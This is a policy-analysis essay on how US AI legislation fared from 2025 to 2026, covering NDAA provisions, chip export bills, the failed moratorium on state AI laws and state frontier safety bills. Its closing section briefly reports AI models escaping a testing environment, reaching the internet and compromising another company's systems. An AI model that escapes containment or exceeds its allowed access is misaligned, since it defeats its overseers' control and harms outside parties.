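Nobody had much reason to oppose the AI provisions. They funded researchers, coordinated agencies and required nothing of companies. The leaders of the committee responsible for the subject had written them together, so no chair had cause to object. When a fight over the NDAA later broke out, it was about other issues, and large majorities in both chambers wanted the defence bill to become law.

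A few paragraphs of a very long law led to the risk framework, which has since become a standard reference for AI companies and regulators. But this approach is a poor model for someone who wants binding rules, since the act passed so easily because it had none.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2024. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December, but the House didn't vote on it. Congressional leaders then added it to a year-end spending bill, a typical must-pass vehicle, but dropped it when they shortened the bill after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package.

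So the sponsors reintroduced the stand-alone bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again by unanimous consent on 13 February. A House committee approved it 49 to 1 in April, and the House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April, under suspension of the rules. Trump signed it on 19 May.

This success had several causes, and it's hard to say which mattered most. Cruz had become chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. Large platforms, including Meta, supported it, and the First Lady campaigned for it. Cruz could also cite the case of a constituent, a Texas teenager named Elliston Berry. A classmate had made fake nude images of her, and Snapchat took them down only after his office intervened. Civil liberties groups warned that people would abuse the removal rule to censor lawful speech, but they didn't persuade any senator to object on the floor.

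The bill fits the practitioners' advice on constituents much better than their advice on must-pass bills. Berry's case involved something that had already happened to a family in the sponsor's state, and advocates of rules to prevent extinction can't point to a case like that.

### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act to make chip companies offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. He first introduced it as a separate bill. By September 2025 it was in an amendment to the 2026 NDAA that Roger Wicker, the Armed Services chairman, had prepared (Akin Gump, *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, 2025), which is about as strong a starting position as a bill can have.

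The Senate passed the NDAA, including Banks's provision, by 77 to 20 on 9 October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Senators were voting on the whole defence bill, so the tally does not show how many supported GAIN AI. The House had passed its own version without the provision a month earlier, by 231 to 196.

That gave opponents a chance to block the provision. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and the Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied against it. Microsoft and Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop it. The negotiators left it out in early December, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying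 Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) calls a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia.

The House passed the final NDAA by 312 to 112 on 10 December, and the Senate passed it on 17 December, again by 77 to 20. No member of either chamber had to vote on removing GAIN AI. Banks has since said that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill. That is a small sum for a company of its size, but the president's adviser also opposed the bill, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much each influenced the outcome.

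The provision may have lost partly on its merits. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that it would have restricted exports of chips that posed no threat to national security. The paper adds that the provision might not survive the negotiations because the House version had nothing comparable. A provision that only one chamber has passed needs a negotiator who will give up something else to keep it, and few negotiators from the president's party will do that if the White House opposes it.

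Other AI provisions survived. The law bans the Pentagon from using AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, requires security standards for the AI systems the Pentagon buys, and restricts American investment in Chinese AI. Section 1535, the provision closest to the safety community's concerns, sets up a committee of senior defence officials to forecast the development of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and plan for the risks. An earlier version defined artificial general intelligence, but the enacted text doesn't.

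Kraus doubts that the Pentagon will carry out the safety provisions with much enthusiasm, since its own strategy accepts "the risks of imperfect alignment" in order to move fast. All of these provisions either set rules for the government's own spending and systems or restrict dealings with China. None requires an American developer to test a model before releasing it to the public.

### The defence bill for 2027

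Banks tried again in 2026 with a tougher bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of the best chips to China. By mid-July he had gotten it into the Senate's NDAA, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It became one of three export control bills that members wanted to attach to the NDAA, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

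The defense bill itself was in trouble for a while. On 14 July, a Senate vote to begin work on it failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, because Democrats objected to the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version later that month by only 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, analysts such as Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's text (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The bill is called "must-pass" because Congress habitually passes it, but advocates can't control whether a war or a dispute over base names will break that habit.

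Attaching the chip bills also required the approval of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first backed them publicly on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of both chambers had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. On 5 December, the main AI provisions stood as follows.

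| Provision | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Leaders agreed to attach it |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Leaders agreed to attach it |
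| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching controls | Leaders agreed to attach it, after softening a ban on servicing into a permit requirement |
| Human control of weapons | Keep humans in authority over the use of lethal force | In the Senate committee's bill; final outcome open |

Nobody had voted on the final text, so the provisions could still be dropped late in the process, as GAIN AI was. But the chip bills were in a much stronger position than GAIN AI had been a year earlier. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes a wave of hostility to Nvidia in both parties. On the day of Scott's announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia also had less to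 defend, since it had already told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

This time, at least one of the measures also had a record in the House, where the Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act in March. But the larger change since GAIN AI was in what other Republicans thought of Nvidia, not in the sponsors' approach, since Banks used the same vehicle both times.

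The provision on weapons came from Senator Mark Kelly, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Kelly sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, so he could add it during the markup. Outside groups were still pressing for such provisions in October, when the Center for American Progress asked for strong limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

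Senators had also at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Few people would think to look for such an exemption there, but it could matter a great deal to anyone who hopes the leading companies will slow down together, because antitrust law limits what competitors can agree among themselves.

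The chip provisions had opponents until the end. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued in November for leaving them out. People who are losing a debate on substance commonly ask for a "clean" bill to try to win on procedure instead.

### Which assumptions the record contradicts

The three examples show that a provision needs a majority, but a handful of people decide whether that majority gets to vote, and on what. A newcomer might reasonably assume that persuading a majority is enough. The National AI Initiative Act became law without a separate vote in either chamber. GAIN AI was in a bill that 77 senators supported, and the negotiators removed it without a vote. Spending a year briefing 100 offices would be a mistake if it left no time for the chair of the Banking Committee.

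Newcomers may also celebrate too early. When GAIN AI entered the Senate text, Americans for Responsible Innovation announced it in MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, but three months later the provision was no longer in the bill. A former congressman runs the group, so inexperience doesn't explain the announcement. The group may have wanted publicity to make the provision harder to remove. But a donor who read the announcement as a final victory would have been wrong. It would also be wrong to treat an authorisation as a budget. The 2026 law authorises $150 million a year for two years to police investment in Chinese technology, but the Treasury still needs the appropriations committees to provide the money.

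Bad timing is the easiest mistake to document. On 18 November 2026, a blogger who admitted to having no legal experience posted *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* on LessWrong (Rehman, 2026). Rehman pointed out that "periodic" inspections give smugglers time to move their chips before the auditors arrive, and that a year is a long time to wait for the tracking requirement. Both points are sensible, but by then negotiators were already settling the final text in private, and Rehman was reading the version a House committee had approved in March. The same post might have changed a word or two of the bill if it had been sent before the markup.

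Rehman partly understood this, and suggested pressing the Commerce Department to move faster than the law's deadlines. This advice has merit because the March text lets Commerce choose among several ways of tracking chips, of which periodic inspection is only one. Someone who is eight months too late to influence Congress could still influence that choice.

The practitioners are mostly right about stand-alone bills but overstate their case. A bill that regulates powerful companies is very unlikely to pass alone. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did, after the must-pass bill carrying it collapsed, because almost nobody in Congress was willing to oppose it. Attaching a provision to a larger bill solves the problem of floor time but not of a determined opponent, who then only has to persuade a few negotiators to drop it instead of finding 41 senators to block a vote.

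It is harder to establish whether ignorance of procedure hurts newcomers much. Banks lost even though he is a senator and his text was in the chairman's own amendment. Showing that newcomers do worse would require comparing how often their requests become law with how often similar requests from established groups do. Hardly any groups publish these figures, though the watchdog POGO (2026) reported what happened to its requests for the 2027 defence bill. A similar report on the 15 proposals the Center for AI Policy sent for defence and spending bills would be a useful start.

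## The attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, federal politicians have made four main attempts to stop states from regulating AI, through a budget bill, the annual defence bill, an executive order and a bipartisan House draft. Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption, and it usually replaces them with a federal standard. It has not enacted any of these proposals.

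The first attempt ended in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the budget bill. Safety advocates were on the winning side, and people now cite the vote as evidence for all four of the practitioners' complaints. Reporters covered the fight almost hour by hour, and their reports don't entirely match the advocates' account.

### A ten-year moratorium in the budget bill

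Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws. A year later, House Republicans added a ten-year version to the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws, including existing ones. Congress had almost never blocked state laws without setting federal rules to replace them, as this moratorium would have done. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that it would probably have covered.

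The House passed the bill in May by one vote. On 3 June, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she hadn't known the 940-page bill contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, according to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. With that margin, her no vote would have defeated the bill.

An anonymous lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that it came mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The lobbyist called the firm "less experienced" than the big technology companies, much as practitioners describe safety newcomers. The big companies also wanted a moratorium but feared that asking for one would look greedy. If the account is right, the firm's request got much further than those companies expected.

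In the Senate, the moratorium first had to satisfy the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget policy out of budget reconciliation bills. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore replaced the House's plain ban with a funding condition. States would have to comply with the moratorium to get money from a $42.45 billion broadband programme, to which the bill added $500 million, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared this version on 21 June. Axios (2025) reported that $25 million for infrastructure agreements had helped the section qualify by giving it a small effect on the budget.

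Her ruling surprised people who knew the Senate well. Jason Van Beek had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide before becoming chief lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. He had assumed that the moratorium was too obviously a policy proposal to survive, and told Obsolete he was "caught off guard". Senator John Cornyn and Vice President JD Vance had also predicted that it would fail. Even experienced people can misjudge procedure, at least when the decision belongs to one official.

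MacDonough then reopened the question and asked for a rewrite on 26 June, amid a dispute over whether the text put all $42.45 billion at risk or only the new $500 million, as Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported. In an internal memo that day, Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), had concluded that the text probably put the full amount at risk. The revised version put a state's share of the $42.45 billion at risk only if the state accepted some of the new money. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, still disputed this on 30 June.

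Linking the moratorium to broadband money solved Cruz's problem with the rules but created a political one. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts, but by Obsolete's figures the money equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. Opponents could tell senators from rural, mostly Republican states that the moratorium threatened internet service in their states. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concludes that the link backfired.

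### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, they would need four Republicans to join them. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky were likely to do so, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic.

Time (2025) names children's online safety and Nashville's music industry as two of Blackburn's core issues. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 makes people liable for using AI to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission. Nashville Scene reports that on 18 June, Blackburn and Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, held an online press conference with Cantwell and Washington state's attorney general to oppose the moratorium.

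But Blackburn was also bargaining. Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025) reported that she had privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that would spare existing laws such as the ELVIS Act. That same week she gave the Senate majority leader a letter, reportedly also signed by Hawley and Paul, asking him to drop the moratorium. She could apparently accept preemption if it spared certain laws.

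On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause with exemptions for laws on child safety and on people's names, images and voices. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn also hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act. Cruz could help because he decided which technology bills his committee took up.

The exemptions were weak because the new text protected the listed laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate. A comma separated the condition from the list, which suggested that it applied to every item and not only to the last, common law (law made by judges). Companies could probably also sue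 a state that tried to enforce an AI law, so lawsuits might delay even a law that survived.

At about 8 p.m. on Monday, Blackburn withdrew from the deal. In a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". An hour later, she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and the Democrats together had 50 votes, and Susan Collins of Maine then signed on. At around 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1.

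The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, said Republican leaders knew they had lost and wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party before the final vote on the budget bill. Cruz himself voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. Chilson called the result a "really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. He had reason to make the defeat look narrow, but Monday evening's count supports his account. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who opposed the moratorium, quotes and accepts Chilson's explanation in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*.

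### Who changed Blackburn's mind

Many groups have claimed some credit for the moratorium's defeat. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, cites its Capitol Hill meetings and the more than 60,000 supporters it mobilised. The Tech Oversight Project's *The Senate's Stunning Rebuke of the AI Moratorium* mentions polling and last-minute calls to conservative offices. Transformer credits Encode, LawAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), among others. Each of these groups opposed the moratorium, but that doesn't show that any of them changed a vote.

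The conservative activist Mike Davis and the podcaster Steve Bannon have a stronger claim to credit for the reversal. On Monday morning Davis persuaded Bannon to give him the first hour of Bannon's show, and the two spent the day urging listeners to call their senators. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Davis and Bannon were entirely responsible. Van Beek agreed, even though his organisation had lobbied against the moratorium and could have claimed some credit. However, Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon persuaded her.

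Opponents of the moratorium included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. On 30 June, the day before the vote, a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, collected statements from more than a dozen organisations.

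| Who | What they did | What it probably contributed |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | 40 opposed the moratorium; Tennessee's joined Blackburn on 18 June | Showed that protecting state laws wasn't only a Democratic cause |
| Republican governors | 17 wrote to congressional leaders around 27 June | Added pressure, but Blackburn made the deal two days later anyway |
| LawAI | Published its analysis late on 29 June | Showed that the exemptions might not work; Cantwell's side quoted it the next day |
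| Child-safety groups | Joined a coalition of over 130 organisations that attacked the compromise on 30 June | Told Blackburn that the people she meant to protect rejected the deal |
| Songwriters | Songwriters of North America wrote to senators on 30 June | Probably little by itself, as Blackburn had cited musicians since at least mid-June |
| Bannon and Davis | Campaigned on air and by phone on 30 June; Davis counted 9,000 contacts with senators | Made it safer for a Republican to break the deal |

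In the student's retelling mentioned earlier, LawAI's analysis reached Blackburn's desk and she learned from it that she had been duped. There is no public evidence that she read it, but in her statement she objected to the language of the deal, as LawAI did. The analysis appeared about ten hours before Davis called Bannon to say that the compromise was "actually worse than the original", and the pair later told listeners about a huge loophole. LawAI may have supplied the point that Bannon's audience then repeated to senators, though Davis is a lawyer and could have found the loophole himself.

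Country music's part is also easy to exaggerate, because the industry mattered mostly as an interest Blackburn already wanted to protect. When she spoke against the moratorium beside Cantwell in June, she praised Tennessee's singers, songwriters and musicians, according to a Senate Commerce Committee transcript. The songwriters' letter to senators came much later, from a national group.

The moratorium would have failed earlier if arguments alone had decided the outcome. Opponents had been saying for weeks that it would cancel state protections and replace them with nothing, but on Monday morning it still seemed to have enough votes. A much narrower argument worked because it showed a senator that she hadn't got what she had negotiated for.

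Relationships alone probably don't explain Blackburn's decision, since she broke an agreement with a chairman who could help her bill. According to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), the fight could make it harder to return to the Kids Online Safety Act. Relationships may have mattered more at the White House. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, but Trump never endorsed it in public. Davis told AP, in *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), that he had texted Trump to advise staying neutral. If Trump had publicly backed the deal that night, more Republicans might have stood by it.

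Constituents' interests best explain Blackburn's behaviour. She wanted to protect the same state laws when she proposed two years, when she accepted five and when she voted for removal. She was also about to run for governor of Tennessee, so she had another reason to care about the state's powers. But Tennessee's other Republican senator, Bill Hagerty, had the same constituents and wasn't among the known rebels, so local interests seem to matter only when a legislator has already taken them up.

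Senate procedure also helped the moratorium's opponents. A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, which is why Cruz could hope to pass the moratorium without Democrats. But senators can also propose unlimited amendments to such a bill and force votes on them, so opponents needed only a simple majority to remove the moratorium. They would have had no such vote if it had been in the final text of a defence bill.

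Catastrophic risk was almost absent from the public debate, and the safety groups won by helping to defend laws that others had pushed for. Mowshowitz noticed only one prominent exception, the podcaster Joe Rogan, although Greene had also warned about Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Transformer guessed that the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only state rules on extreme risks. That is speculation, but Blackburn had been willing to accept a deal that would have stopped such rules for five years.

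### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 through the NDAA for 2026. UnHerd (2025) described this as an attempt to "smuggle" the moratorium into a defence bill and listed opponents as different as Bannon, California's Democratic governor Gavin Newsom and Florida's Republican governor Ron DeSantis.

Practitioners recommend attaching provisions to this sort of bill, but the timing was poor. Neither chamber had included preemption in its version, so the negotiators would have had to add it at the last stage. The bill also needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. The final text came out in December without preemption, and Republican leaders said they would look for another bill to attach it to.

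Preemption failed even though the president and House Republican leaders wanted it, so relationships with the most powerful people were not enough. The argument for it wasn't weak either, and many opponents accepted that a single national standard could be useful, including Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator from Cruz's state, Texas. But supporters had no agreed standard to offer, and Paxton had a more immediate concern. She told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Texas had just passed a law on AI and children when she heard about the summer's moratorium, and that its legislature wouldn't meet again for two years.

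State interests and the need for Democratic votes probably explain the outcome best, though the negotiations were private and outsiders can't be sure. Even the White House found it easier to remove a provision from the bill than to add one. David Sacks, at the White House, wanted negotiators to remove the GAIN AI Act and add preemption. They removed the GAIN AI Act but did not add preemption.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An attempt to put the same kind of pressure on states had already failed in the Senate.

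SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* describes the order as prohibiting state AI rules but adds that it "didn't exactly do anything". The second is more accurate, because an order can't cancel a state law. EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed every federal preemption effort since that December, makes the same point in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). To block a state law, the administration needs a court to strike it down or the state to back away from it. Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

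People with access to Trump could get this order without persuading legislators or voters, so it is the only episode that relationships alone could explain. It also produced the least durable result. The administration still made a concession to the side that had won that summer. The order directed White House aides to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave state child-safety laws in place. Blackburn had failed to get a reliable version of that exemption from Cruz.

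### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium in the House but had also said in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing." On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft law that congressional aides had been working on before their trip to Austin. Two more members from each party joined them.

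The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, so it was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The office also expected the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized", with state attorneys general able to enforce the federal replacements.

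In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk. The draft defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to cover the possibility of a model evading human oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also require the outside audits mentioned earlier.

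This was much closer to what the safety community had asked Congress for, but its leading groups opposed the trade. Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it didn't offer enough to justify overriding the states.

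An advocate who cares mainly about catastrophe could reasonably accept the draft, giving up three years of state rules on development in exchange for twice-yearly audits and large fines across the country. The draft would have left most state laws on children, deepfakes and discrimination alone, provided they dealt with use rather than development. Its main drawback is that only Congress could respond if developers created a new kind of danger during those three years, and Congress has been slow to respond to AI. A later Congress could also extend the ban.

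ARI's relationships with its allies probably influenced the decision as well. It had spent a year fighting preemption alongside child-safety groups and state politicians. If it had then accepted a deal that was good for frontier safety, those allies would have had reason to doubt it in the next fight. Practitioners tell newcomers to build coalitions, but being in a coalition also limits which deals a group can accept.

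ARI launched an advertising campaign in Massachusetts the same week to put pressure on Trahan at home. This was the most direct application of the practitioners' advice about constituents. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The advertisements can't have caused much of that reaction, because Democrats had been criticising preemption for a year, and labour unions and consumer groups also disliked the draft.

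Organised interests within the Democratic Party fit the outcome better than arguments or relationships alone. Carson and Steinhauser opposed the draft despite its safety provisions, and the support of three respected members from each party did not win over more of their colleagues. The timing was also bad. *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), a news story posted by Senator Warren's office, reported the day before the draft's release that the chance of passing any AI bill that year was shrinking.

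### Blocking a provision and passing one

The groups that defeated the moratorium could support the same amendment without agreeing on what AI law should contain, because the amendment only deleted text. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Bannon disliked big technology companies, governors wanted to keep their powers, songwriters wanted to protect their voices, and safety groups wanted states to remain free to regulate frontier models.

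Mowshowitz thinks this changes which arguments advocates should use, because opponents of a bad bill can honestly raise any good objection, even if it isn't their main one, but people who want to pass a law should explain what they want it to do. A commenter disagreed, suggesting that if concerns about child safety and copyright could defeat the moratorium when warnings about extinction could not, the obvious lesson is to fill a safety bill with things that other groups want. The moratorium fight can't settle this disagreement, because nobody in it was trying to pass a safety law.

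Blackburn's later bill is a better test. By April 2026 she had her own federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office listed its supporters in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, including ARI, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI, Davis's Article III Project and the Nashville Songwriters Association. Blackburn had led the revolt against the earlier provision, and much of the coalition that had helped to remove it in two days now supported her bill, but Congress had not passed the bill by December.

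Preemption had no clear path either. Trahan had moved on to the FRONTIER Act, which would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats had won both chambers in November and would take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) and two co-authors expect differing state laws to survive the change in control, but think the new Congress could bring a federal standard. A bill to set one would still need Trump's signature and enough Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

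## Frontier safety bills in California, New York and Congress

Safety advocates had helped create some of the state laws they defended against preemption. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on companies that build frontier AI, and Encode, the small nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed, campaigned for both. Getting a law passed is a harder test of a newcomer's skill than stopping one. Advocates faced a second test in Congress in 2026, when several alarming incidents gave them something like the crisis some had been waiting for.

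### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to have a "kill switch" for their models, among other things, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and a later Illinois law as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. States have since added some stronger duties.

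| Bill | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Included a kill switch | Vetoed, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Largest developers publish safety plans; incident reporting | Signed, 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reporting | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus outside audits | Enacted, 2026 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency designates independent organisations to assess new frontier models | Signed, 2026 |
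| California AB 1405 | The same agency sets up a registry of AI auditors by 2029 | Signed, 2026 |

Encode officially co-sponsored SB 1047, as California allows outside groups to do, and also worked on SB 53. The same governor vetoed the first bill and signed the second. By then the bill's text and allies had changed and AI had advanced for another year, so it is hard to credit the signing to any one of these changes.

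The weaker text probably mattered most. Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, concedes that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily when SB 53 made the plans compulsory. A governor takes little risk by requiring companies to do what they already do. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 contained a kill switch, even though by September 2026 Encode had more allies, AI models had escaped their developers' control, and Newsom was signing new AI safety laws. If better coalition work had been enough, the provision should have had a good chance of coming back by then.

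A bill's text and the coalition around it also affect each other. Investors mobilised against SB 1047, while Anthropic helped shape SB 53 and OpenAI said it had not opposed that bill. A milder bill draws less opposition, which its sponsors can easily misattribute to better diplomacy.

Revanur argues that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed. This may be true, since a first bill can teach legislators the subject and make the second look moderate. But she sponsored the failed bill, so she has an obvious reason to see its defeat as useful, and nobody can know whether SB 53 would have passed if it had come first. The sequence does count against a warning from one practitioner, JohnofCharleston, that asking too early for a radical policy marks the asker as "not serious". Encode asked for more than the governor would sign and was still a credible sponsor the next year, so the harm to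 its reputation can't have been very large, at least in Sacramento.

The RAISE Act followed a similar pattern with different legislators, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, and matters here mostly as a precedent. Revanur says each state's law makes the next one easier because governments are more comfortable following an example. She notes that Illinois passed outside audits, which California had not. California passed its own auditing laws a few months later, which fits her account.

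### What Encode's founder learned

Revanur started Encode at 15 as a network of student volunteers. In May 2026 she told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that it had been hard to turn volunteers' energy into results, so Encode began bringing together groups that already had a stake in AI policy. These include conservatives worried about families, mothers whose children died after using AI companions, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors.

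This is close to what practitioners tell newcomers about constituents, and Revanur seems to have learned it by trying the alternative first. Her best examples, though, come from defending state laws against Congress, where allies only had to agree on what they opposed, so these examples are weaker evidence about how SB 53 passed. Revanur says Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines" so that it doesn't dilute its aims to please every partner, but outsiders don't know where those lines are and so can't tell whether Encode has kept to them.

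Revanur values SB 53 mainly for building up regulators in states that are rich and quick enough to act if the federal government doesn't. She doesn't claim that the law makes anyone much safer by itself. Its success therefore depends on what officials do with it, and an advocate who moves on once it is signed would miss the part she values most. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) likewise treats California's choices in carrying out the law as important well beyond the state.

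Her motto for uncertain situations is "if you do everything, you will win". The rule is optimistic but untestable, because the group can blame any failure on something it hadn't tried yet. It is also little help to an organisation with three full-time employees, which has to leave most things undone.

In her advice to new advocates, Revanur says that politics rewards people who can build relationships and find the message that moves each audience, while AI safety circles reward people who question every careless remark. Getting good at one habit, she says, tends to weaken the other. A person can become so fluent in a message that they never ask whether they believe it. This may explain why newcomers expect too much from argument. They come from a community that respects people for spotting flaws in a claim, and then meet officials who have no time to defend the claim and little reason to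 change position if they lose the argument.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", in which two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Members of Congress also cited two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had restricted under an export law because of their hacking abilities. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In direct response, a House bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would tell the government's testing centre to track how far AI systems can improve themselves.

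In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. The post drew 100 million views.

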